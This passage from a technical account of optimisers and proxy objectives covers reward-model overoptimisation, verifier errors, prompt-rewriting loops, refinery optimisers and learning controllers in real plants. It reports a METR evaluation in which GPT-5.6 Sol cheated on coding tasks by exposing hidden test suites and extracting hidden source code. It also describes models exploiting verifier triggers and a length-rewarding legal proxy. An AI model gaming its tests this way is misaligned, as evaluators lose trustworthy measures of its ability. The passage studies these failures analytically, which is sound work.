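Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the true values of possible answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they prove that

expected gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

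where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. If pM is 1,000, the bound stops rising at a K of 7.6, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 5,400 answers. Beyond that point, more optimisation cannot raise the bound without more data.

Tests of the formula used a gold scorer with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, which were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that each proxy could reach grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Doubling √(log M) from its value at 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion comparisons. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns.

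The pattern also held when Aouad and colleagues added random noise that changed 33.6% of the labels, although the fit was slightly looser. This agrees with their theory, in which noisy labels reduce the attainable gain by at most a constant factor and do not change how it depends on M.

The bound explains where the gains stop but not why the gold score falls afterwards. In the proof, the proxy is a correctly shrunk Bayes estimate, the average true value given the comparisons. Optimising such an estimate harder never lowers the expected goal, but real reward models lack this guarantee. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a language model on the proxy, and they did not test human preferences.

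### The tails of two reward models

If a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get a very high reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues therefore tested whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores. They used an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, which has 7 billion. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Starling also scored 16,000 shorter texts that the language model Llama 7B-chat had generated.

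The OpenAssistant scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on Llama's texts looked approximately normal. The Starling scores on random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but may still have been light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the results on Llama's texts because a trained language model is a more realistic starting policy than random tokens.

In a direct search for token sequences with very high Starling scores, the best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts, but Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35. At the same KL divergence, a developer could pick the best of about 1.7 million ordinary answers, which would raise the average reward far more.

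These measurements suggest light-tailed errors but don't establish them, because Kwa and colleagues measured the whole reward, the sum of the goal and the error. Both parts could have heavy tails that cancel in the sum, although Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely. Sampling can also miss rare errors. If one text in 100,000 received a huge false score, 16,000 samples would include such a text only about 15% of the time, while a search over 60,000 answers would find one about 45% of the time.

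Light tails would not be enough anyway, because the safe case also requires the error to be independent of the goal.

### Random and systematic errors in verifiers

For tasks with a checkable answer, developers often replace the reward model with a verifier, which may be a program that compares the final answer with an answer key, a set of tests run on the model's code, or another language model acting as judge. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of verifier errors and conclude that the kind of error matters more than its rate.

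Let ρ⁺ be the chance that a verifier accepts a wrong answer, and ρ⁻ the chance that it rejects a correct one. If errors are random, correct answers earn an average reward of 1 − ρ⁻ and wrong ones earn ρ⁺. The difference is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

On one set of maths problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so J (one minus the two error rates) was about 0.90. A language-model judge on the same set rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so J was about 0.50. In theory, random errors multiply the speed of training by J. Training makes no progress if J is zero, and it teaches the model to give wrong answers if J is negative.

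Experiments broadly support this. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on the maths test MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. Tolerance of reversed rewards varies a great deal, however. A Llama model of similar size collapsed with 30% of the rewards reversed, even though J was 0.4. In code generation, false acceptances did more damage than false rejections at the same J.

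Systematic errors, which depend on some property of the answer such as a word or a format, are far more dangerous if the model can learn to produce that property. In a controlled experiment that the survey describes, Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept any answer containing the word "python". The share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. With a similar error triggered by the opening "Certainly", accuracy was 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not become more common, because it offered too little advantage over answering the question. The drop in accuracy depended on this advantage multiplied by how often the model used the trigger before training.

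The same has happened with errors that nobody planted. One language-model judge tended to approve answers that opened as if reasoning were about to follow. After another model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs contained only the words "Thought Process:". Training against a different judge collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly into empty answers.

Systematic errors do not always lead to collapse. In one study, incomplete code tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.2. A maths checker that rejected correct answers in unusual formats left final accuracy at 51.8%, compared with 54.5% after the researchers repaired it. The model did not learn a trick to avoid solving the problem in either case.

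If a developer knows both error rates, subtracting ρ⁺ from each reward and dividing by J makes the reward correct on average. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tests two corrections for verifier noise, on both artificial errors and the errors of a real rule-based checker. Such a correction assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. It cannot fix a reward that always accepts "python", because the error is no longer random once the model has learned to output the word.

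An error rate measured before training may also be out of date. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. An analyser that an engineer calibrated only at the old set points may have the same problem.

### Keeping whatever scores better

Many AI systems improve themselves by proposing a change, testing it on a small set of questions and keeping it if the score goes up. A plant controller that tries new set points and keeps those with higher readings works the same way. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies this process with language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model is given its current instruction and four questions it got wrong, and writes four new versions of the instruction. The loop scores each version on n selection questions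 and keeps the best one if it scores higher than the current instruction.

Their model of one round is

measured gain = true gain + shared error + own error

The shared error arises because every new version is compared with the same current instruction on the same questions. If the current instruction scored too low by chance on those questions, all the new versions look better than they are. Each version also has its own error, which differs between versions. The total noise can be large. With an error variance of 0.1 per question, which is within the range Hu and Tang observed, the measured gain has a standard deviation of 7.9 percentage points with 16 questions and 2.0 points with 256.

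Let s be the standard deviation of the true gains and e that of the own errors, both normally distributed. On fresh questions, the measured gain of the best of K versions exceeds its true gain, on average, by

κe²/√(s² + e²)

where κ is the average of the largest of K standard normal values, or 1.03 for four. This is the optimiser's curse for a single round. If s is 7 points and half the noise variance belongs to the own errors, the excess is 3.6 points with 16 questions and 0.3 with 256.

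The excess among accepted changes is larger when most proposals are harmful, because a harmful change needs a lucky measurement error to look like an improvement. Hu and Tang prove that if every proposal is equally harmful and the loop draws fresh questions for each round, performance declines steadily even though every accepted change shows a measured gain.

For example, suppose every change a plant controller proposes lowers true yield by 1 point. It tries four changes in each round, and their measured gains have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. About half the rounds will produce at least one apparent improvement. After 20 rounds, the controller will have accepted about ten changes and recorded a total gain of about 6 points, but true yield will have fallen by about 10. Testing more changes in each round would speed up the decline, and taking more readings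 of each would slow it.

Most real loops reuse the same questions in every round, which may limit the damage. If the current instruction scored 10 points too high through luck, a new version without the same luck must be more than 10 points better to replace it. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It would block many harmful changes, but it could also keep an instruction that won partly by luck in place of a better one.

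### What happened in whole runs

Hu and Tang used small Qwen models on three tasks: TREC, which sorts questions by the type of answer they seek; Banking77, which sorts messages from bank customers; and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They measured true performance on 600 held-out questions for each task. In exploratory runs, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites helped, depending on the model and task, so most proposals in the loops were indeed harmful.

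They then wrote down their hypotheses before running a new study with eight runs per condition. The table shows results for the simple rule that accepts any measured gain. The gap is the final score on the selection questions minus held-out accuracy, and all figures are in percentage points.

| Task and model size | True gain, 16 questions | True gain, 256 questions | Gap, 16 questions | Gap, 256 questions |
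|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7 billion | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The prediction about the gap had the most support. The gap was 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points with 256, although the reduction on Banking77 narrowly missed statistical significance.

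Other predictions failed. Hu and Tang expected a larger selection set to produce better instructions. It did on TREC, but on GSM8K the difference was within the noise. No acceptance rule or set size gained more than 3.1 points there, so there was little improvement to find. They also expected the simple rule to lower accuracy on Banking77 with 16 questions, as it had seemed to in the exploratory runs. Four of the eight runs lost accuracy, but the average loss of 0.6 points was no larger than its standard error. This does not contradict the theorem about steady decline, because the theorem assumes fresh questions and these loops reused theirs.

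Stricter acceptance rules did not help either. One rule applied the Bayesian correction, using a prior from pilot runs, and accepted a change only if the corrected gain was positive. With 16 questions it ended 2.1 points below the simple rule on average, with a 95% interval from 4.3 below to 0.1 above. Another rule picked the best version on half the questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. It ended 1.6 points below the simple rule, which could be due to chance.

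A rule for accepting changes can be too strict. In eight runs of the smaller model on TREC with 16 questions, a conventional significance test accepted only two changes, neither of them harmful. The simple rule accepted 22, four of them harmful, but ended 7.4 points higher. With so few questions, the test rejected most of the real improvements along with the bad changes.

For changes accepted in the first round, Hu and Tang's noise model predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points with 16 questions, close to the observed 9.1. On Banking77 alone, however, it predicted 7.0 and the observed figure was 12.9. For changes accepted after an earlier success, the average overstatement was 5.2 points, less than the 9.7 the model predicted for fresh questions. Lock-in would produce this difference, but Hu and Tang did not isolate it as the cause. When they drew new questions every round in one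 setting, the final gain did not improve.

### Well-tuned starting points and other optimisers

A one-sentence instruction is a poor comparison for a working plant, which operators have usually tuned for years. Hu and Tang also started a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from an instruction that was already good. In the four planned runs per task, loops with 16 selection questions had average reported gains of 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. With 256 questions, the reported gains were 5.4 and 3.3 points, and the held-out gains were 4.3 and 1.8. Nearly all the reported progress with the small set was noise. The larger set did better on both tasks, although four runs are too few to establish the size of the difference.

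The same overstatement appeared in two published tools that optimise instructions, GEPA and MIPROv2. With 16 validation questions, GEPA's measured gain on TREC was 38.8 points when the real gain was 19.2, and its measured gain on Banking77 was 18.8 when the real gain was 1.2. Using 256 questions did not improve the instructions that GEPA found. For the same number of evaluations, the smaller set gave less accurate scores but let GEPA try about ten times as many versions. MIPROv2 tested the same number of versions with either set, and its real gain on TREC rose from 5.8 points with 16 questions to 11.4 with 256.

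Testing on fresh questions gives a more accurate measure of a loop's progress without changing its acceptance rule. Hu and Tang scored the original and latest instructions on 64 questions that had played no part in selection. This added 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number a loop with 16 questions already used, and the reported gain was no longer overstated on average. Its typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, still about as large as the average true gain. Detecting a gain of a few points would take several hundred questions.

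The study covers only small models, instructions and tasks with automatic scoring.

### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

In a small experiment in *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer yes-or-no legal questions, rewarding it for citations, legal jargon and length. Careful selection would not have helped, because the reward did not depend on correctness, which mattered most, or even on whether the model gave an answer.

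After training, accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7%, and the share of questions the model answered in the required form fell from 90% to 11%. The model was right on 66% of the roughly 35 questions it still answered in that form, compared with 56% of those it had answered before training. Thirty-five questions are too few to show whether its legal ability had changed.

Sahoo and Shenk argue that withholding an answer is the best policy under such a reward. Their proof assumes that the answer line has no effect on the rewarded features, so leaving it out neither raises nor lowers the reward. The experiment's design was a stronger cause of missing answers. Responses could contain at most 256 tokens, the reward kept rising for text longer than that, and the instructions put the answer at the end. As the responses grew to fill the limit, many probably stopped before the answer.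 The experiment cannot distinguish a learned habit of withholding answers from answers that the limit cut off, and it was also a single training run.

Both explanations involve a proxy that rewards non-committal text. The developer could require the answer first, stop rewarding length before the limit, and add a reward for correctness. These fixes depend on someone noticing that answers have disappeared. Sahoo and Shenk had built a separate warning score for text that only looks authoritative, but it depended almost entirely on length. The score was already high before training and rose with the proxy to nearly its maximum, so it could no longer distinguish good responses from bad ones.

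### When an agent corrupts its own test

An agent that can act on its test environment may change the measurement directly. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which it tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. This is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The test suite contains over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to the Transformer news article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

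METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies to score better. The model sometimes submitted intermediate work containing code that revealed a hidden test suite. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

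The estimated time horizon depended mainly on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The figures diverge because they depend on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails two and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator excludes those six tasks. Repeating the tests would estimate each rate more precisely but would not show which one describes the model's ability.

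None of the three treatments solves the problem. Counting every detected cheating attempt as a failure can underestimate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. It can also overestimate that ability, because undetected cheating still counts as success. Leaving out the detected attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It relied partly on other test results from OpenAI and on the general trend in AI progress to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

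METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the post, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions. It also notes that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the detected rate may not hold outside that test.

A conventional plant optimiser cannot read hidden source code, but it can still corrupt its own measurement, as in the earlier example of the cooled sample line. Monitoring for tampering helps, but detecting fewer cases does not prove that fewer occur. METR finds the open cheating partly reassuring because evaluators could see it, and says it might worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they could have learned to avoid detection.

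## Observations of controllers at work in industry

Working plants have faults that few simulations include, such as outdated feed data, drifting instruments and operators who override the software. Their records can therefore reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate. But detailed public records are rare, even for real-time optimisation (RTO). Mendoza and colleagues, who include an engineer at the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, say there is no consensus on whether RTO raises profits and too little experimental work to settle the question.

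### Three months of refinery records

Câmara, Quelhas and Pinto (2016), in *Performance Evaluation of Real Industrial RTO Systems*, examined two commercial real-time optimisation (RTO) packages from different suppliers, each running on a crude oil distillation unit at a Brazilian refinery. They compared the design of both packages but reported operating results for only one, which they call Tool A. Its model has about 100,000 equations, and the data cover 1,000 runs over three months.

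The model describes only a steady plant, so the software first has to check that the plant is steady. One test compares the overall variance of a signal, s², with the variance of the differences between successive readings, s_d²:

R = s_d²/s²

R measures how much neighbouring readings differ relative to the overall spread. If the readings vary independently around a constant level, R is close to 2. If the signal drifts, neighbouring readings stay close together while the overall spread grows, so R falls. The signal counts as steady if R is above a threshold.

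Tool A lets the engineer set a minimum, τ, for the top of the fraction:

R = max(s_d², τ)/s²

Suppose a drifting flow has an s² of 4 and an s_d² of 0.4. R is then 0.1, and the flow fails the test. If the engineer sets τ to 8, R becomes 2 and the same flow passes.

Over 23 days, the original test would have classed eight of the refinery's signals as steady between 0% and 6.8% of the time, and five of them never. With the refinery's settings, Tool A classed the same signals as steady between 81.1% and 99.5% of the time. The original test was too strict here. Filtering and frequent sampling had made neighbouring readings similar, which led the test to reject a stretch of about 200 minutes that looked steady on a chart. But Tool A was slow to detect changes, and it sometimes classed a flow as steady while it was still moving. Câmara and colleagues say the right test is the one that lets the RTO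 find the plant's true optimum, but nobody knows where that optimum is, so this can't settle which test to use.

The feed data were also poor. The refinery had no continuous analysis of its crude oil. Its database could be out of date, light components could evaporate in storage, and operators sometimes blended in streams from elsewhere in the refinery. The software therefore estimated 11 parameters that describe how the crude boils. The crude changed about once a week, yet many of these estimates often moved by as much as 20% between runs about an hour and a half apart.

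Engineers had set limits on the parameters to keep them realistic. One parameter was at its limit in 92.1% of the runs where the fit converged, and another in 81.7%. Once a parameter reaches its limit, the fitting routine cannot move it any further to reduce the disagreement between model and plant, so it distorts other parameters instead.

The fit converged in only 59.7% of the runs. It compared 49 quantities with their predicted or assumed values. Each would have contributed about 2% of the total error if the assumptions about noise had been right, but two temperatures had median contributions of 22% and 16%.

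Câmara and colleagues question whether structural plant-model mismatch is the main source of uncertainty in a working RTO system, since bad data can produce wrong results even with a good model. Modifier adaptation, which corrects the model's slopes with measured ones, would have the same problem because it also depends on detecting when the plant is steady. They add that methods of this kind are almost unused in industry because they require extra measurements.

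### Predicted profits and later calculations

Câmara and colleagues compared profits in two ways. The first, which they describe as the most common measure of RTO performance, is the predicted profit at the new set points minus the calculated profit at the old ones. This difference is positive whenever the optimiser works, because it chooses the set points with the highest predicted profit. The median predicted gain was only 0.01%, which would be €1 an hour for a unit earning €10,000 an hour.

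The second comparison is between the predicted profit and the profit calculated at the start of the next run, after the plant has moved to the new settings. The median difference was negative, so the plant usually fell short of the forecast, which is the pattern the optimiser's curse would produce.

Câmara and colleagues conclude that the RTO added useless variation to the set points and that its changes could have lowered profit. The unstable feed estimates strongly support the first conclusion, but the second is less certain. If the model estimates profit at €10,000 an hour and predicts €10,001 after a move, and the next run calculates €9,950, the move may have been a mistake. But the feed may also have become worse, or the software may have refitted the model to unlucky readings. All these figures come from the RTO's own model, not from measurements of profit.

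The tiny median gain is also ambiguous, because the first few runs may have moved the unit close to its best operating point and left later runs little to gain. The records include no comparable period with the system off, so they cannot show how much the refinery would have earned without RTO.

Real-time optimisation software should leave the set points where they are if the predicted gain is smaller than the variation that noise alone causes between runs. Câmara and colleagues recommend this kind of statistical check, which they say commercial software usually lacks.

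### Why RTO disappointed its users

RTO is much less common than advanced process control, the control layer below it. The undated *Oil & Gas Journal* article *Real-time optimization for refining* reported about 100 large RTO applications in refining, compared with 5,000 applications of advanced process control.

In *Real-Time optimization as a feedback control problem*, Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad (2022) list several problems with real-time optimization (RTO), including the cost of building models, the wait for the plant to reach steady state, calculations that fail to converge, and conflicts with production planning. They add that companies without specialists to maintain the system often switch it off. They favour simpler feedback methods, so they have some reason to stress these problems, but several of them also appear in the refinery records. *Real-time optimization with online learning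 for pressure swing adsorption* (2026) still lists the wait for steady state and the mismatch between model and plant as limits of RTO.

Cutler, Golden and Johnston, who built these systems, offer a further explanation in *RTO has not Realized its Potential Due to Conflict with MPC* (2014), which is that two optimisers with different models solve the same problem. The model predictive controller (MPC) receives targets from the real-time optimiser (RTO) but has its own simpler optimiser. If the MPC's model shows that it cannot meet all the targets and limits together, it usually ignores the lowest-ranked variables until a solution exists. The solution can jump as variables drop out, which makes the plant unstable. Cutler founded the company behind an early MPC product and was promoting a remedy, so this is partly a supplier's diagnosis.

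The conflict with planning comes from a fault in the objective, which better sensors would not correct. A real-time optimiser (RTO) for one refinery unit needs prices for products that go to the next unit and have no market price at that point. Suppose such a product is priced at €550 a tonne, but is worth only €500 to the refinery and costs €520 to make. The RTO will record a gain of €30 on each extra tonne while the refinery loses €20.

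Reducing measurement noise may bring only a modest benefit. *Identifying structural mismatch for optimization models*, a thesis that examined a heat exchanger, a reactor, a distillation column and an ethylene furnace, found that reducing a sensor's noise raised overall profit by less than 0.4%. That could still be a lot of money at a large plant, and the gain depends on how sharply profit falls away from the optimum.

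Performance also declines over time. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* (2006) reports that MPC and RTO applications commonly deliver only half their original value within three years. For MPC, it describes four typical outcomes:

- 25% fail within months of starting up;
- 40% fail within about three years, with inadequate support and no monitoring;
- 25% continue with reduced benefits, with good support but no monitoring;
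- 10% deliver increased benefits, with adequate support and online monitoring.

The article leads into a case study of monitoring software, so these figures are also part of a sales pitch. The article's description of how controllers fail is more useful. Valves stick, analysers drift, heat exchangers foul, and the engineers who understood the system move to other projects. A plant's aims may also change. If engineers tuned a controller to maximise throughput when the plant could sell everything it made, the controller may perform badly when demand falls and the owner wants lower costs.

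Yokogawa's *Avoid the 5 Most Common Pitfalls when Implementing Real-Time Industrial Applications*, a supplier's blog post, describes systems that fell out of use after their engineer was promoted for the project's success. PTQ (2025), a refining trade magazine, also describes having a responsible person on site as essential. These accounts support one another, but few include measurements.

### Claims that optimisation paid

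In Control Global's *Smart manufacturing for excellence in process plants*, the engineer Umesh Mathur says that refineries and petrochemical plants have used real-time optimisation (RTO) successfully for more than 35 years. He cites documented payback times ranging from less than a month to two years, but the interview includes neither the documents nor the number of failed projects. He adds that systems that only advise operators, leaving them to change the set points, hardly ever provide lasting benefits.

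*Improving Delayed Coker Unit Margin*, by Chellani, Uzun and colleagues (2026), gives a more detailed account of a real-time optimisation (RTO) system at SATORP, a refinery in Saudi Arabia. Two of them work for KBC, the supplier, and two for SATORP. The system runs on a delayed coker, a unit that heats heavy oil residue to make lighter products and solid coke. It maximises the value of the products minus the costs of feed and utilities, within the limits in the control layer below. It can recalculate while the plant is unsteady because it uses a table of how each set point affects the others, which it updates when the plant is steady.

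Chellani and colleagues report that the programme paid for itself in less than three months, but they base this on improvements that consultants found during the project, some of which the refinery made before the optimiser was running. Engineers also updated the control layer below the RTO, which brought separate benefits. They say that the optimiser added more, and that dashboards track the amount, but they give no figure and do not explain how the dashboards calculate it. The payback claim may be true, but it is the supplier's and the customer's own assessment of the whole programme, and they give no payback time for the optimiser alone.

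The refinery also had trouble setting prices for the coker's intermediate products. The project team agreed on a method and updated the prices regularly. This was sensible, but an error in the prices will not show on the dashboards if the dashboards and the optimiser use the same prices.

### Learning controllers in real facilities

Controllers trained by reinforcement learning have begun to run real equipment. Two reports give enough detail to compare their objectives, limits and results.

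In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a controller on two plants that cool water for air conditioning. One served several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The team came from Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind, and Trane, which supplied the building control systems.

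Every five minutes, the controller considered 100,000 possible combinations of settings. Neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination and whether it would break any limits on temperatures and other readings. Picking the lowest of so many predictions invites the optimiser's curse, but the controller had some protection. It trained several networks and used the standard deviation of their predictions, σ, as a measure of uncertainty. It normally chose the combination with the lowest value of

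predicted energy + ασ

where α sets the level of caution. Suppose α is 1, setting A has a predicted power of 500 kW with a σ of 10, and setting B has 490 kW with a σ of 40. The controller picks A, at 510, over B, at 530. It applied a similar margin to the predicted readings that had limits. Sometimes it explored instead and favoured uncertain settings in order to learn from them.

Like Singha's method, this protects only against errors that cause disagreement, so it would not protect against an energy meter that always reads low at certain settings.

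Luo and colleagues could not guarantee that future readings would stay within their limits. They permitted small violations and adjusted the system by hand when necessary. The building's own control system also checked each action and could change it.

The objective was the energy used by the cooling plant, which does not include the fans that move air through the buildings. A controller could save energy at the plant by supplying slightly warmer water, but the fans might then use more. Only a limit on the water or air temperature would prevent this, because the controller would be rewarded for the saving at the plant.

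The controller alternated daily with Trane's rule-based controller. The reported savings were about 9% at the university and 13% at the mixed-use building. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), each test lasted about three months, outside the peak cooling season, and used a tuned baseline. The tests are good evidence of savings under those conditions but weaker evidence of savings in the hottest weeks. The survey treats them as field experiments, not as proof of wide and lasting use.

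The same survey found no public primary source establishing what type of controller is used in the better-known cooling of Google's data centres, so it does not count that case as confirmed reinforcement learning. However, Luo and colleagues say their core algorithm is similar to the one used there.

A more recent test had a less favourable result. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for the heating network of a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The network has two gas engines that produce heat and electricity, a boiler and a heat store. The controller decides when to run each as electricity prices change.

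The controller's designers tried to account for more than the energy bill. The reward counted electricity, gas and maintenance costs, with penalties for missing the required temperature, switching equipment on too often and running the engines too briefly. The designers set the penalty weights using the existing rule-based controller as a reference. A separate rule kept each engine running for at least three hours.

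In simulation, the learning controller cost less than the rule-based one. In a three-day run on the real network, it was stable but cost 8.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 8.3 for the rule-based controller. Three days are too few to show that it would cost more over a year, but the result does show that an advantage in simulation may not carry over to a real network.

Errors in the simulator are one possible reason. After calibration, its total electricity figure was still off by 6% over two days, and its gas figure by 5%. These errors are larger than the 3.6% difference in cost between the controllers. As with the feed parameters at the Brazilian refinery, several calibrated parameters had also reached the edge of their permitted range, which again suggests that the model or the measurements were wrong.

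| | Luo and colleagues | Lademann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Energy used by the cooling plant | Operating cost plus penalties for missed temperatures and frequent switching |
| Explicit limits | Ranges for the settings; limits on predicted readings | Store temperature of 45 to 85 °C during production; minimum engine run of three hours |
| Override | Building system checks actions and can return to its usual rules | Rule-based control takes over if the store leaves its temperature range |
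| Length of run | About three months at each site | Three days |
| Baseline | Trane's rule-based controller | The factory's rule-based controller |
| Reported result | 9% and 13% less energy | Cost 3.6% higher |
| Who measured it | The developers and the supplier | The research team |

Some reported savings do not come from a live comparison. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) reports a saving of about 4% in a compressed-air system from keeping the pressure lower than the installed controller does. It plots the pressure under both controllers for the same day, but one system cannot run under two controllers at once, so at least one of the curves must have been calculated. The paper stresses that the pressure stayed below the upper limit of 8 bar. When a controller saves energy by lowering the pressure, the minimum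 pressure that the equipment on the network needs is the more important limit.

### A diesel engine that recognised its test

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency issued Volkswagen a notice of violation covering about 482,000 diesel cars. Their engine software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to recognise the official laboratory test. During the test, it ran the emission controls fully and the cars met the limit on nitrogen oxides. On the road, it made the controls less effective, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit.

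Engineers designed the software to do this, so the case is not evidence that a controller would discover such a strategy by itself. It does show that accurate measurements can mislead if they cover only a narrow and recognisable set of conditions. The same cars would have passed with more precise laboratory instruments. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions by testing cars on ordinary roads.

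Industrial owners make a mistake if they check emissions or equipment only during scheduled audits. A learning controller could exploit this by performing well only during audits, without any intention to deceive, if its readings differed during an audit and its reward depended on the result. Unannounced checks under normal operating conditions would give it less opportunity to do so.

### What field records leave out

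Published results are a selected sample. Suppose many plants try a controller that has no effect, and their measured savings vary around zero with a standard deviation of three percentage points. If only the plants that measure a saving publish, the average published saving will be about 2.4%. This is selection on noise again, this time by the companies. A supplier that presents its best site as typical would overstate the savings even more.

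The bias in published cases need not always favour the technology. *Managing Process Plants for Failure* (Lydon, 2011) reported that leading users of real-time optimisation saw it as a competitive weapon and did not discuss their successes. Success and failure rates therefore cannot be worked out by counting published cases.

Even a complete record of running time can mislead, because it doesn't measure how much benefit a controller provides. The 2006 Oil & Gas Journal article cites average running times for advanced controllers of 86% in a Shell survey and 77% in a study of ethylene plants. It also describes operators who narrow a controller's limits until it provides little benefit. Such a controller still counts as running, and its recorded running time may be high because it can hardly do anything.

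Suppose a reactor's controller maximises yield but may not exceed 345 °C. If catalyst wear becomes serious only above 350 °C, the controller could run for years without visible harm. This record would be evidence that the objective was safe with the limit in place, but not that the objective itself was sound. If the owner raised the limit to 365 °C because of this record, the limit would no longer protect the catalyst.

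An accident-free record also can't rule out rare accidents, just as a few hundred clean laboratory checks can't rule out rare analyser errors. If ten similar controllers have each run for five years without a serious accident, the true rate of serious accidents could still be as high as about 6% a year per controller.

Detailed records are more useful for finding faults than for estimating how common they are. Records from one refinery showed that a commercial optimiser can treat data as steady when they are still changing, and can refit its description of a crude oil every hour or two even though the crude has not changed. Engineers elsewhere can check their own systems for both faults.

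## Trials that test a controller on its own plant

The Brazilian refinery's records did not show what the unit would have earned without its optimiser. An owner can find out with a switchback trial, which runs the controller on some days and the old practice on others, in a random order fixed beforehand. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, trace the design to studies of dairy cows in 1938 and 1941. Researchers alternated each cow's diet because cows differ so much in milk yield. Industrial plants differ too, so comparing a plant with itself is usually fairer than comparing it with another plant.

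### Switching in random order

No meter can record a saving, because a saving is energy that the plant did not use. The Efficiency Valuation Organization (EVO) publishes a protocol for estimating savings. The usual method compares energy use before and after a change, adjusting for differences in weather or output. EVO's working draft *IPMVP Core Concepts* also describes an on/off test for changes that engineers can easily reverse, such as new control logic. The test compares two adjacent periods, one with the change on and one with it off, each long enough for stable operation. Engineers may have to repeat it in other seasons or at other production rates.

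Small energy savings are hard to detect by comparing use before and after a new controller is installed. As a rough guide for most buildings, EVO's *M&V Issues and Examples* treats savings above 5% of annual use as large enough to estimate reliably from daily or hourly readings of the main meter, so a controller that saves 3% falls below that threshold.

Switching many times in random order helps because gradual changes in the plant then affect both sides of the comparison. *Demonstrating the reliability of randomized measurement and verification for switchable control retrofits* tested this on two years of hourly data from 639 buildings. The researchers calculated the effect of a hypothetical change to the chilled-water temperature, so they knew the true saving. Random switching improved accuracy by a median of 74% over the before-and-after method, and typically took 36 weeks instead of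 104. Its estimates were also much closer to the true saving when a building's occupancy changed partway through. Since nobody switched any real equipment, the study is better evidence about the statistics than about how a plant responds to frequent switching.

Strict alternation is simpler, but it can coincide with another two-day pattern. If a crew cleans a filter every second morning, one controller might always run with the clean filter.

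### How many days a trial needs

The number of days depends on the size of the saving, δ, and the day-to-day variation, σ. For a comparison of two averages, each side needs

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/δ²

independent days. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the two controllers are equally good. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the saving if it is real. For a 3% saving and a standard deviation of 6%, n is about 63, so the trial takes 126 days. A 9% saving would need only about seven days on each side, but a 1% saving would need about 565.

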